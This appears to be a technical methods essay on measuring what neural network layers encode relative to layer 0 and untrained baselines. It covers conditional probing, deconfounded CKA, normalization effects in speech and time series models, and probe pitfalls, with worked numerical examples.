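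## How to measure at layer 0 and what the result shows

A probe's accuracy at one layer is hard to interpret without knowing how well a probe could already read the factor before the first block. The procedure below tracks a factor from the raw input through the front end and the blocks. It combines checks that Wei and Wu, Hollowell, Leung and others mostly used separately.

1. Make pairs of inputs that differ only in the factor, such as a recording and a copy with twice the amplitude.
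2. Record both versions at the raw input, after the fixed steps, at layer 0 and after each block. Keep the values at every position.
3. At each of these points, measure how far apart the two versions are, using a distance that doesn't depend on how large the activations are there.
4. At each point, train the same kind of probe to read the factor, with the same training examples and the same number of entries. After the fixed steps, this probe is the normalization-only control.
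5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on several untrained copies of the network, with the fixed steps unchanged.

### Choosing the distance, the probe and the control

Wei and Wu's distance is relative to the length of the original vector, so if all the vectors at a layer share a large common component, every change there looks small. A researcher can avoid this by dividing by the typical distance between two different inputs:

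$$D_\ell = \frac{\operatorname{median}_{x}\,\lVert h_\ell(T(x)) - h_\ell(x)\rVert}{\operatorname{median}_{x\neq y}\,\lVert h_\ell(x)-h_\ell(y)\rVert}$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the vector for input $x$ at point $\ell$, and $T$ is the change. A value of 0 means the change doesn't move the vector, and 1 means it moves the vector about as far as swapping in a different input would.

Cosine distance, like CKA, ignores overall scale, so it can't be used to study amplitude. In text, a change can alter the number of tokens, as lowercasing "Hawaii" does in Llama 2. The positions then no longer correspond, so the researcher has to compare averages or final tokens.

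Many text factors cannot vary alone. For example, replacing "wonderful" with "terrible" changes the word as well as the sentiment. In such cases only the probes are useful, and the researcher has to check what else differs between the groups of inputs.

"The same kind of probe" means the same design, trained afresh at each point. In *INSIDESSL*, Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026) trained a decoder for each layer of several speech models to rebuild the sound's spectrogram, then fed it vectors from the other layers. Decoders trained on deep layers worked well on earlier ones, but decoders trained on early layers failed on deep ones. A probe trained at layer 0 and reused at layer 10 could therefore fail just because the network had rearranged the information.

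The untrained copies need random embeddings as well as random blocks, because training shapes layer 0 too. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) use this design on three small language models in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, starting from the embedding output and repeating the analysis on a re-initialized network. The design is easy to copy, but the results need independent confirmation because one figure caption attributes a key ratio to "mock data".

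### Four profiles

Plotting the distance or probe score against depth gives a curve, or profile. Four simple shapes support different conclusions.

| Profile | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| Zero from the fixed steps onward | The fixed steps remove the factor. Any weights would give this result, so it is no evidence about training. |
| High from layer 0 onward | The factor is available before the first block, so the blocks did not need to compute it. |
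| Rising with depth | The blocks make the factor easier to read. If the untrained copies show no rise, training is responsible. |
| Falling with depth | The factor reaches the network, and later layers respond to it less or make it harder to read. A fall in distance that the untrained copies lack is evidence of learned invariance. |

Averaging over positions can make a real difference look like zero. Suppose a researcher delays a click in a recording by half a second and averages the vectors over all frames. The average barely changes because it includes nearly the same frames in a different order, even though the fixed steps preserve the click's timing. Comparing the output of the fixed steps entry by entry, before averaging, avoids this mistake.

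A high score at layer 0 can come from the embedding's greater width, which is easy to mistake for an effect of training. For example, suppose a time series model's front end uses a small nonlinear network to turn each patch of 16 values into a vector of 768 entries. A linear probe might identify a rhythm with 60% accuracy from the 16 values and 80% from the 768. Random nonlinear combinations of the 16 values could help the probe just as much, so the researcher has to compare the trained embedding with an untrained one of the same width.

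Probe scores can rise because attention moves information between positions. In "not terrible", the layer 0 vector for "terrible" cannot reflect the word before it. If the first block copies a trace of "not" into that position, the accuracy of a probe for "not" could go from chance to perfect there. But the information was already present at layer 0, one position to the left, so a probe given the layer 0 vectors for both positions would detect it.

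A probe's scores may fall in later layers only because the probe is too weak. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda found that linear probes predict a voice's pitch best from the early layers of speech models. They interpret the later decline as the models discarding acoustic detail, but the models could also have encoded pitch in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

Their robustness tests help to separate these explanations. They altered recordings and measured whether the vectors for two altered copies of the same frame were more alike than vectors for unrelated frames. In WavLM, sensitivity to pitch shifts fell with depth, which agrees with the probes. In wav2vec 2.0, the pitch probe score also declined towards the end, but the sensitivity score for every kind of alteration rose sharply in the last two layers, from about 1 to 3. This disagreement makes the declining probe score alone weak evidence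 of invariance. It doesn't prove that wav2vec 2.0 responds more strongly to pitch in those layers, because the sensitivity score also rises when vectors for unrelated frames become more alike, which seems to happen there.

### Why subtracting the layer 0 score is not enough

A researcher might measure what the blocks contribute by subtracting the probe's score at layer 0 from its score at a later layer. This works if the later layer keeps everything useful from layer 0 and adds to it. If the later layer also loses some of that information, the loss cancels part of the gain.

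Suppose a probe has to identify the part of speech of 1,000 words. For 900 of them, the word itself determines the answer. The other 100 are words like "light", which can be a noun or an adjective, and each reading is correct half the time. At layer 0, the probe gets the 900 right and half of the 100 right by guessing, so it scores 95%. A later layer might encode the part of speech of the 100 ambiguous words but nothing about the rest. A probe on that layer would get those 100 right and, say, 300 of the other 900 right by guessing, for a score of 40%. Subtracting the layer 0 score from this one gives −55 points, even though the later layer encodes the part of speech of every ambiguous word.

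In 2021, Hewitt and colleagues proposed conditional probing to deal with this problem. It gives the probe the baseline $B$, here the layer 0 vector, alongside the later layer's vector $h_\ell$:

$$\text{conditional score} = \text{score}([B;\,h_\ell]) - \text{score}([B;\,\mathbf{0}])$$

The semicolon joins two vectors end to end, and $\mathbf{0}$ is a vector of zeros that takes the place of the missing layer. In the example, the probe can get all 1,000 words right with both vectors and 950 with layer 0 alone. The later layer therefore adds 5 percentage points, which is the conditional score.

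#### Usable information

Hewitt and colleagues measure the scores in bits of usable information, an idea they take from Xu and colleagues (2020). A researcher first chooses a family of probes $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear ones. For a representation $R$ and a label $Y$, $H_\mathcal{V}(Y\mid R)$ is the lowest average uncertainty that any probe in the family can reach, where the uncertainty for one example is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. A probe that always gives the correct label a probability of one half leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Usable information is the reduction that comes from seeing $R$:

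$$I_\mathcal{V}(R \to Y) = H_\mathcal{V}(Y) - H_\mathcal{V}(Y\mid R)$$

If the family contained every possible function, this would equal mutual information.

#### Parts of speech in ELMo and RoBERTa

Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on ELMo, a 2018 language model with an embedding layer and two recurrent layers, and RoBERTa, a twelve-block successor to BERT from 2019. Linear probes classified each word as one of 17 parts of speech.

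Earlier work found more syntactic information in ELMo's first recurrent layer than in its second. Subtracting the embedding's score reproduces this result, with 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The conditional scores are 0.22 and 0.20, so the gap is half as large. Much of the apparent loss in the second layer was information that the word already provided.

RoBERTa shows the difference more clearly. The table gives the scores that follow from the uncertainties Hewitt and colleagues report.

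| RoBERTa layer | Score minus layer 0 score, in bits | Conditional score, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

The blocks' contribution seems to shrink by a fifth between layers 4 and 12 when measured by subtraction, but by only about 3% when measured by conditional probing. Most of what fades was already available at layer 0. The practical effect is small, because the accuracy of a probe on one layer alone falls only from 97.6% at layer 4 to 96.9% at layer 12, compared with 90.8% at layer 0.

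Some curves still vary across layers after conditioning. For the sentiment of whole sentences, the conditional score falls from 0.188 bits at layer 7 to 0.076 bits at layer 12. RoBERTa's last layers therefore make the sentiment information that the blocks added harder to read with a linear probe. Subtraction gives a similar result.

#### What a conditional score leaves open

A layer can have a conditional score of zero either because it has lost the factor or because it copies layer 0 perfectly and so adds nothing. The researcher also needs the ordinary probe scores to tell these cases apart.

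In the part-of-speech test, the baseline contains only the embedding of the word being classified. If attention copies a neighbouring word's embedding into that position, the copy may help the probe and would then count as new information. Adding the neighbours' embeddings to the baseline would remove this ambiguity but make the probe much wider. The ambiguity is less of a problem in the sentiment test because that test averages the vectors of the whole sentence, so every word contributes to the baseline.

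The row of zeros makes the two probes nominally the same size, but one has twice as many informative entries as the other. With few training examples, that probe can fit accidental patterns and do worse on new data. In theory, extra information never lowers the score, because the probe can ignore it. A clearly negative conditional score is therefore a sign of too little data or poor training.

ELMo and RoBERTa are small and old by current standards, and neither generates text one token at a time, as most language models now do. The formula applies to any network, but part-of-speech information may not survive to the last layers of newer models.

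### Taking input similarity out of CKA

CKA has a similar baseline problem, because two networks can score high merely by preserving the similarities among their inputs.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with 20 small photographs and the first layer of ResNet-18, an image network. They made two "random" networks by adding strong noise to every weight of a trained one. CKA was 0.99 between these two networks but only 0.95 between a pretrained network and a copy fine-tuned on similar photographs, although the second pair should have much more in common.

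Their correction works on the tables of similarities between inputs. Let $K$ be the table for one layer, with one row and one column per input, and let $K^0$ be the table for the inputs themselves. They subtract the multiple of $K^0$ that best fits $K$:

$$\tilde{K} = K - \hat{\alpha}K^0, \qquad \hat{\alpha} = \frac{\langle K^0, K\rangle}{\langle K^0, K^0\rangle}$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds the results. They do the same for the other network, then compute CKA from the two corrected tables. Because subtraction can leave a table that no set of vectors could produce, they first replace each corrected table with a nearby valid one. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. The same subtraction works for RSA, with distances in place of similarities, and doesn't need the replacement step.

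A larger test supports the correction in early layers. Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with 50 networks trained on the small photographs, and counted how many of these pairs scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks, all of the pairs passed this test with corrected CKA, while either none or 28% passed with plain CKA, depending on how the random networks were made. From the fifth block on, almost no pairs passed with either version. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deep layers differ because the two photograph collections contain different kinds of objects. If so, we shouldn't expect any similarity measure to match them.

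#### The linear assumption

The correction assumes that each layer's similarity table is a fixed multiple of the input's similarities plus something unrelated. Cui and colleagues checked this by adding squares and higher powers of the input similarities to the regression for a trained ResNet-18. The fit improved slightly in deep layers and barely at all elsewhere. They acknowledge that deep layers may mix input similarity with other structure in ways that subtraction cannot undo. Subtracting the previous layer's table instead of the input's helped in deep blocks, but it also removes any structure that arose in earlier layers.

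Normalizing each input separately breaks the assumption. It divides input $i$ by its spread $s_i$ and input $j$ by $s_j$, which divides their similarity by $s_i s_j$. This factor varies from pair to pair, so no single $\hat{\alpha}$ can match it.

#### Raw or normalized input

The choice of $K^0$ therefore matters whenever the front end normalizes each input. For example, the series −1, 0, 1 and −10, 0, 10 rise, while 1, 0, −1 and 10, 0, −10 fall. Z-scoring each series makes the two rising ones identical and the two falling ones identical. Suppose two networks do nothing except pass on the z-scored series.

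If the researcher computes $K^0$ from the raw series, the regression explains only about 36% of the squared size of each network's table. The remainders are the same for both networks, so the corrected CKA is exactly 1. She would wrongly conclude that the networks share structure beyond that of the input, when all of it comes from the normalization. If she computes $K^0$ from the z-scored series, the subtraction leaves nothing to compare, which is correct because the two networks do nothing beyond normalizing the input.

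Using the table for layer 0 also removes the similarities that the trained embedding contributes. The output of the fixed steps is better for studying what training did, while layer 0 is better for studying what the blocks did. For text, the researcher can use layer 0 or a table of how many tokens each pair of texts shares.

Cui and colleagues applied the correction to a language model, XLM-RoBERTa. They fine-tuned it on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian and tested whether it changed more for languages less like English. The rank correlation between a language's similarity to English and the model's similarity to its original version was −0.36 with plain CKA and 0.92 with the correction, but this result comes from only four languages. On another test, predicting which image networks would have similar accuracy on corrupted photographs, the correction raised the average correlation only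 from 0.139 to 0.145.

### Layer 0 and untrained controls in speech models

Speech models show clearly why both baselines are necessary, because their convolutional layers already transform the input considerably before the first block. Pasad uses the output of these layers as layer 0 and compares every later layer with it using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for weighted sums of the entries in each of the two layers that correlate as strongly as possible with each other.

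In untrained networks, similarity to layer 0 changed little with depth. In wav2vec 2.0, it fell in the middle layers and rose again near the end, which matches none of the four simple profiles. Pasad attributes this curve to the training task. Wav2vec 2.0 is trained to recover hidden parts of the layer 0 features, so its last layers come to resemble them again. In Whisper, which is trained to produce text, similarity to layer 0 kept falling. Because the features wav2vec 2.0 recovers were already present at layer 0, the late rise doesn't show that the blocks restored something the front end had removed.

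Pasad also compared each layer with a mel spectrogram. In models trained on raw waveforms, the match was closest in the last convolutional layers or the first blocks. Untrained convolutional layers also showed some similarity, presumably because convolutions filter sound somewhat like the spectrogram's frequency bands do. But the untrained layers scored no higher than the lowest scores of the trained models, so training accounts for most of the resemblance.

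#### Profiles that change with the instrument

Pooling frame vectors by averaging them affected Pasad's results in a test of whether two recordings contain the same word. The smaller versions of wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM did about equally well when a trained linear method compared their averaged vectors with word identities, but WavLM did far better when Pasad judged the recordings directly by the cosine distance between their averaged vectors. Aligning the two recordings frame by frame before comparing them narrowed the gap. wav2vec 2.0 improved the most, because its frames contained information about the word that averaging made hard to use.

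Even the shape of a profile can depend on the measure. Pasad measured how much information each layer of the speech model data2vec carried about individual speech sounds. The score peaked at layer 4 and then fell with CKA, stayed high through the middle and late layers with linear classifiers, and had two peaks with CCA. A researcher using only CKA would report that the information fades, even though linear classifiers can still recover it in the late layers.

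Pasad found that CKA was also hard to interpret because its scores were so low, never above 0.4 for speech sounds and words or 0.2 for meaning. This criticism concerns plain CKA between activations and labels, and it isn't direct evidence about the corrected version, which Cui and colleagues designed for comparing networks.

#### A spectrogram as the baseline

Sadok and Alameda-Pineda likewise define layer 0 as the output of the convolutional layers, and they add a mel spectrogram as a reference. One of their measures, entropy, describes how evenly the frames of a recording spread over different directions. They divide it by its largest possible value, which makes the narrow spectrogram and the wider network layers easier to compare. In most models, this normalized entropy falls from about 0.82 at layer 0 to about 0.75 at the last layer. The spectrogram's entropy is much lower because its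 variation is concentrated along a few directions.

The models in this study receive waveforms, so the spectrogram is only a familiar reference and does not measure what the fixed steps pass on. The gap between the spectrogram and layer 0 could come from training or from the convolutional architecture alone. Measuring an untrained copy would help to distinguish the two, but Sadok and Alameda-Pineda follow a network from its random starting weights only for their other geometric measure, curvature.

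Curvature is the average angle, in radians, by which the path from frame to frame turns. In most of the trained models, it is about 1.4 in early layers and 1.2 in deep ones, and the spectrogram's is lower. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda describe the drop with depth as the network "unfolding" its representation. Before training, however, a HuBERT model had a curvature of about 1.16 in every layer. Training quickly raised it to about 1.42 throughout, and it then fell in the deeper layers. The deep layers of the trained models are therefore close to the untrained value, while the early layers remain well above it. The deep layers may still have learned something, since very different geometries can have the same average curvature.

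The front end could also affect their main robustness test, which applies a random mix of noise, pitch shifts, masking and changes in gain (volume). If a model's software normalizes each recording, as is standard for wav2vec 2.0, the change in gain never reaches the network. Measuring the response to gain alone, both after the fixed steps and at layer 0, would show how much of the robustness comes from the normalization.

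## Experiments that let the factor past the front end

If software normalizes the volume of recordings before they reach a speech model, a researcher can't learn how the network would respond to a change in volume, even by measuring every layer. A network that preserves amplitude behaves the same on normalized recordings as one that discards it. To distinguish them, the researcher has to vary the volume of the input that reaches the network.

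A researcher can vary the factor after the normalization, so that the change reaches the trained network's weights. She can also retrain the network without the normalization and see what it learns when the factor is available. If the front end already lets the factor through, she can instead make it equal in all the raw inputs and check whether her result still holds.

### Random gain before or after normalization

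Wei and Wu used the first approach in a small experiment. They trained two transformers to fill in hidden parts of the input. Each had two blocks and vectors of 128 entries, and used the same normalization as their Raman encoder. During the 300 training steps, they multiplied the inputs by random numbers between 0.5 and 1.5 and added random offsets between −0.3 and 0.3. They did this before the normalization for one network and after it for the other.

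Suppose a normalized spectrum contains the values −1, 0 and 3, and the random gain and offset are 1.5 and 0.3. If they are applied after normalization, the network receives −1.2, 0.3 and 4.8. Normalization removes them if they are applied before it, so the network still receives −1, 0 and 3.

Wei and Wu applied the gain and offset after the normalization in both networks, so neither network could benefit from the normalization. They measured how far this moved each vector relative to the vector's length, and repeated the experiment with five pairs of networks.

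| Position of the random gain and offset in training | Relative distance before training | Relative distance after training |
|---|---|---|
| Before normalization | 0.334 | 0.336 |
| After normalization | 0.334 | 0.041 |

The network that received the variation became about eight times less sensitive to it, while the other stayed as sensitive as it was with random weights. The algebra guarantees that the second network never received the variation during training, but it doesn't predict the 0.336. Learning to fill in hidden values could have made that network insensitive to gain as a side effect, but here it didn't.

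The training loss fell smoothly in both networks, so someone watching only the loss would not have noticed that the normalization was cancelling the random gains. The same cancellation occurred in Wei and Wu's full Raman model, whose pretraining altered spectra in six ways to imitate physical disturbances. The normalization cancelled the changes in gain and offset almost completely, but the other four, including fluorescence and random noise, reached the encoder.

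Wei and Wu don't say whether the small network had to reconstruct the original spectrum or the altered one. Training would have directly rewarded the network for undoing the gain if the target was the original. To fill in the gaps in the altered spectrum, the network would have needed to keep track of the gain, so the drop to 0.041 would be more surprising in that case.

### Inputs outside the training range

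This test gives the network inputs unlike any it was trained on, so its response might be an accident of training. A network trained on normalized spectra always receives the same spread, and the test multiplies that spread by 1.5. The normalization also cuts values off at 8, but multiplying a peak of 7 by 1.5 afterwards gives 10.5, a value the network could never receive in normal use.

This is a good objection to the claim that the network *relies* on amplitude, because a large response to strange input doesn't show that the network uses amplitude for anything. It is a weaker defence of the claim that the network has *learned to ignore* amplitude, because a network that ignores amplitude only when amplitude never varies has had nothing to learn.

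There is also little sign that unfamiliar input disrupted the network. If training had made the network fragile outside its usual range, its sensitivity should have risen well above the level for random weights, but it rose only from 0.334 to 0.336. A median over many gains could hide a more complicated pattern, though. Plotting distance against gain, starting with changes of about 1%, would show whether the network responds to small changes or only to those that take it far from its training data.

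By contrast, the network that did learn had an advantage, because the test apparently used the same range of gains and offsets as its training. The experiment shows that a network can learn to discount variation that reaches it, but not that it could do so with a tenfold gain.

### Two derivatives that moved closer but transferred badly

Some preprocessing changes reach the encoder without special arrangement. Two of the six pipelines in the Raman transfer study replace each spectrum with its slope. The crude version takes differences between neighbouring values, while the Savitzky–Golay version reduces noise by fitting a smooth curve to a short run of values and taking its slope. The results differ in shape, so normalization doesn't make them identical.

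Wei and Wu report that the trained encoder reduced the relative distance between the two versions from 0.163 to 0.054. They treat this as evidence of learning, although they don't say whether 0.163 is the distance between the normalized spectra or between an untrained encoder's outputs. Only a comparison with an untrained encoder would isolate the effect of training.

A probe trained on either version did not work well on the other, even though the encoder makes the two versions so similar.

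| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Accuracy with normalized spectra | Accuracy with encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| crude derivative | Savitzky–Golay | 59.9% | 61.2% |
| Savitzky–Golay | crude derivative | 77.8% | 56.1% |

From the Savitzky–Golay pipeline to the crude one, the encoder was 21.7 points worse than its own normalization. This was its worst result for any pair of pipelines, and the encoder was worse on all six datasets. In the other direction it was 1.3 points better, so the average deficit for the two directions is about 10 points.

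Vectors can move closer together while transfer gets worse, as a toy example shows. Suppose each normalized spectrum has two coordinates, (10, 3) for substance A and (10, −3) for substance B, and a probe separates them by the sign of the second. Switching derivatives adds 1.7 to the second coordinate, which is 0.163 of the vector's length. The second coordinate becomes 4.7 for A and −1.3 for B, so the probe still classifies both correctly.

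Suppose the encoder turns the original spectra into (10, 0.2) and (10, −0.2), and switching derivatives adds only 0.54 to the second coordinate. The relative distance falls to 0.054, but the second coordinates become 0.74 and 0.34, so the probe labels everything as substance A. The encoder has shrunk the effect of preprocessing by two thirds and the difference between the substances by more than nine tenths.

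Dividing by the distance between the two substances instead of the vector's length would reveal the problem here, because the ratio rises from 0.28 to 1.35. But this measure could also miss the problem if the spectra varied greatly in ways unrelated to the substance. A claim of *usable* invariance therefore requires testing a probe across the change in both directions.

The small network's drop from 0.334 to 0.041 has the same limitation. It shows that the network learned to respond less to gain and offset, but Wei and Wu don't report whether its vectors still distinguished the spectra well.

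They suspect that the derivative result comes partly from the Raman model's tokenizer, which runs after normalization. The tokenizer summarizes patches of the spectrum by statistics such as the mean and standard deviation. Taking a derivative brings the means close to zero and changes the standard deviations, so the tokenizer may be receiving input it wasn't designed for. If so, some of the loss occurs in the front end rather than the transformer blocks. A probe on the patch statistics alone would help test this.

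### Retraining without normalization

A network retrained on raw input receives differences in amplitude throughout training, so amplitude is no longer unfamiliar when the researcher tests the network. But the retrained network is a different network, so its behaviour shows what the training method produces from raw input rather than what the original network would do with it.

The TS2Vec comparison by Feofanov and colleagues shows how hard the results can be to interpret. Normalizing each series improved performance by 2.9 points on the single-channel UCR datasets but reduced it by 1.5 on the multichannel UEA datasets. These figures are averages over three training runs with 100,000 synthetic series. The trade-off remained with two million series, where the gain was 2.2 points and the loss 2.0.

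They attribute this to the encoder relying mainly on amplitude when the series are raw. This would help on the multichannel datasets, where they say a class often shows up as one channel deviating from the others.

#### Test data that was already normalized

The UCR collection complicates this explanation because most of its series were normalized before Feofanov and colleagues used them. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) says that the existing series are already z-normalized and that new datasets will be provided raw where possible. According to *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024), the first 85 datasets are z-normalized, while some of the 43 newer ones are raw.

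Z-scoring a series a second time doesn't change it, so on correctly normalized datasets the two encoders receive the same test series, and any difference in accuracy must come from their weights. This fits the amplitude explanation, since an encoder that mostly describes amplitude would be at a disadvantage when every series has the same standard deviation.

But a simpler explanation may be that only one encoder's training data matched the test data in scale. The encoder trained on normalized series was trained on data with the same scale as the test data, while the other was trained on series of many different scales. The second encoder could therefore have done worse even if amplitude didn't dominate its embeddings.

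Feofanov and colleagues don't report a test that separates these explanations. One could rescale individual series and measure how far each encoder's embeddings move, or z-score every channel of the UEA datasets and see whether the raw encoder loses its advantage. Their best encoder takes both versions of each series, which suggests that raw and normalized input provide different useful information. However, its embeddings have 640 entries instead of 320, so some of its advantage could come from the extra width.

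Even when amplitude is available and informative, a network may not make it easy to use. *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026) warns that the UCR dataset ECG200 is incorrectly normalized. Correct z-scoring would give every series the same sum of squares, but in ECG200 this sum identifies the class perfectly. The best encoder from Feofanov and colleagues receives both the supplied series and a normalized copy, yet a classifier on its embeddings reached only 84%.

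#### Networks that learn to depend on the factor

A network with access to a factor can also learn to depend on it. *Zero-Mean Convolutions for Level-Invariant Singing Voice Detection* (Schlüter and Lehner, 2018) describes singing detectors that become sensitive to volume because music with singing tends to be louder in their training data. These detectors can give different answers for the same recording at different levels. In *Zero-Mean Convolutional Network with Data Augmentation*, Lin and Goto found a related weakness in a network that separates singing from its accompaniment. The network performed worse when the volume changed.

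The zero-mean convolutions in both titles build the invariance into the network. On a logarithmic spectrogram, a change in volume adds the same constant to every value, apart from any floor. A filter with weights 1, −2 and 1 multiplies that constant $c$ by weights that add up to zero:

$$c - 2c + c = 0$$

The filter's output therefore doesn't depend on volume, whatever the training data. A researcher who found this invariance in the activations could attribute it to the constraint on the filter, but not to training.

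Retraining can also produce a network too inaccurate to be useful for study. Ahmed and colleagues' forecasting models had about nine times as much error on unfamiliar datasets when trained on raw input as when trained with RevIN. If the activations of such a model respond strongly to scale, that may reflect failed training rather than what a competent network would learn from raw series.

### Equalizing loudness in the recordings

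A factor that reaches the network may explain a result that is supposed to be about something else. In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) faced this problem because loudness might account for results about emotion. They studied five speech language models, which connect an audio encoder to a language model so that users can ask about a recording.

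They asked each model whether a speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral, and recorded the activations at the position where it produces its answer. They then trained linear probes on three directions in a late layer, chosen to carry information about emotion while lying outside the directions that set the scores of the answer options. On new speakers, the probes were 48% to 95% accurate, depending on the model and dataset, compared with about 25% by chance.

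Loudness could have produced much of this accuracy. In CREMA-D, one of the two datasets, angry recordings were on average 13.7 decibels louder than sad ones, and loudness alone distinguished angry from sad with an AUROC of 0.98. In the other dataset, VESUS, the gap was 5.5 decibels and the AUROC was 0.74.

Peng and Nuchged therefore rescaled every recording to the same root-mean-square level, a standard measure of average amplitude, and ran the models again. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points when they chose new directions and trained new probes, and by at most 3.0 points when they applied the original probes to the equalized recordings. So the probes depended little on absolute loudness, even when they were trained on recordings where loudness was a useful clue.

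#### Whether the front ends had already equalized it

Peng and Nuchged caution that gain normalization in the models' front ends may have contributed to this stability. If a front end already gives every recording the same level, equalizing the recordings beforehand hardly changes the network's input. The probes would then be equally accurate with or without equalization, whatever the network's weights, so the result would not show that the network separates emotion from loudness.

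Comparing the output of the fixed preprocessing steps for each recording and its equalized copy would show whether equalization changed the models' input. Four of the five models use Whisper's encoder or a similar one. Whisper's original preprocessing preserves loudness as a uniform shift in the spectrogram, so if these models kept it, equalization changed their input. The fifth, Phi-4-MM, uses a different kind of encoder and needs a separate check.

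In either case, the emotion probes barely need absolute loudness. The state of the front end affects only whether we can attribute that to the network.

#### Removing loudness from the activations instead

Peng and Nuchged also tried to remove acoustic information after the models had processed the recordings. They used ten measurements of each recording, including its loudness, pitch and duration, to predict the activations along the three directions, then subtracted the predictions. For Phi-4-MM on CREMA-D, this lowered the probe's accuracy from 66.8% to 41.3%, whereas equalizing the recordings lowered it only to 65.5%.

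The regression removes pitch and duration as well as loudness. Even a regression on loudness alone would remove part of the difference between angry and sad speech, because angry speech is louder. The part removed could include differences that the network derived from other cues.

Equalizing the recordings avoids this because it changes only their overall level. A shouted sentence turned down to the volume of a quiet one still has the pitch, rhythm and tone of a shout, which a probe can use.

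## What findings about time series models mean once scaling is considered

Pretrained time series models commonly rescale each series before it reaches any trained weights. Findings about how these models represent amplitude, trends or sudden changes therefore depend on what the scaling preserves.

Chronos divides each series by the mean of its absolute values and sorts the results into bins, with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Its successor, Chronos-Bolt, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, then passes patches of 16 values through a small trained network. MOMENT, a model trained to reconstruct hidden parts of a series, also normalizes its input and cuts it into patches.

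Chronos-2 also standardizes each series, then applies an inverse hyperbolic sine and adds a time index and a mask. Ansari and colleagues report that the front end replaces missing values with zeros. A value equal to the mean also becomes zero, so the network needs the mask to distinguish the two. The time index gives each patch its position, so a probe could read that position at layer 0. In Chronos, by contrast, the layer 0 vector depends only on the value's bin.

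### What scaling does to a step

All three Chronos models compute their scaling statistics over the whole history. Scaling therefore removes differences in size between series (and, in the two newer models, differences in level) but keeps changes within a series. The table shows four series that hold one value for the first half of the history and a higher value for the second half.

| Original step | Chronos, before binning | Chronos-Bolt | Chronos-2 |
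|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −1 to 1 | −0.88 to 0.88 |
| 20 to 60 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −1 to 1 | −0.88 to 0.88 |
| 2 to 10 | 0.33 to 1.67 | −1 to 1 | −0.88 to 0.88 |
| 102 to 106 | 0.98 to 1.02 | −1 to 1 | −0.88 to 0.88 |

In every row, the input still shows that a step occurred and when, but often not how large it was. Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 each receive the same input for all four series, so no probe on their activations could distinguish a step of 4 from a step of 40. Chronos keeps the ratio between the two levels, so it can tell a 2-to-6 step from a 2-to-10 step, but not from a 20-to-60 step.

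In a noisy series, the network can compare the step with the noise. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma_n$ and a share $p$ of the history comes after a step of size $\Delta$. The step adds $p(1-p)\Delta^2$ to the variance, so standardization turns its size into

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_n^2 + p(1-p)\Delta^2}}$$

Standardization shrinks the differences between large steps. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the step comes halfway through the history, steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 become about 0.89, 1.41, 1.79 and 1.94, and no step at that point can exceed 2. The standardized size also depends on when the step occurs, so a very large step that comes after the first sixth of the history becomes about 2.68 instead of about 2.

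Scaling can also make trends of different sizes nearly equal. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a steady rise of 10 over the whole history becomes 3.27 after scaling, and a rise of 20 becomes 3.41. When a quiet series turns noisy, scaling keeps the ratio between the two noise levels but removes their absolute size.

Scaling also carries information between positions before attention does. In Chronos, a history that stays at 2 becomes a row of 1s, but if the series jumps to 6 for the second half, the early 2s become 0.5. A probe on the first position at layer 0 could therefore detect some sign of a step that comes hundreds of values later.

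### Seven concepts in Chronos and MOMENT

Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, generated seven kinds of artificial series and trained linear probes to recover their parameters from the layers of Chronos and MOMENT. Level shifts, trends and the correlation between successive values could be recovered from early layers, and most concepts reached their best scores by about the second block. Changes in variance were easier to recover from deeper layers. The hardest parameters to recover were those of summed sine waves and of sine waves whose frequency varies over time.

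Pandey and colleagues z-scored four kinds of series before giving them to the models. They left level shifts, variance shifts and random walks unscaled, because the size of the values carries the signal in those series. But both models normalize their input, so absolute size still doesn't reach the network.

The next table groups the parameters by how scaling affects them. The grouping follows from the front ends, and Pandey and colleagues don't claim it.

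| Parameter | Effect of scaling | What reaches the network |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between successive values | kept | the same correlation |
| Time of a level or variance shift | kept | its position in the history |
| Frequency | kept | the number of values per cycle |
| Size of a level shift | weakened | size relative to the noise |
| Slope of a trend | weakened | slope relative to the noise |
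| Drift of a random walk | weakened | drift relative to the random steps |
| Overall size of the series | removed | nothing, unless other cues accompany it |

A low probe error for slope therefore suggests that the network represents how steep a trend is relative to the noise, not how many units it rises per time step. Scaling doesn't change frequency, so it can't explain the poor results for frequency.

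The order in which concepts appear may have a simpler explanation than the layered hierarchy of concept learning that the study proposes. Pandey and colleagues pool each layer's vectors into one before probing. If they average them, the pooled vector at layer 0 of Chronos reflects how often each bin occurs but not the order of the bins, because the T5 design adds position information only inside attention. For example, the series 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 would have the same pooled vector at that layer.

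The bin counts are enough to identify a level shift. Some values lie near zero and the rest near the new level, so the counts show the size of the shift and, from the share of values at the new level, its timing. The counts may not be enough for a variance shift, because a history that is quiet for the first quarter and noisy afterwards has about the same counts as one that is noisy for three quarters and then quiet. A probe on the average can't tell these apart until attention has added information about order. Variance shifts could therefore become readable later than level shifts even if the two concepts were equally hard for the network.

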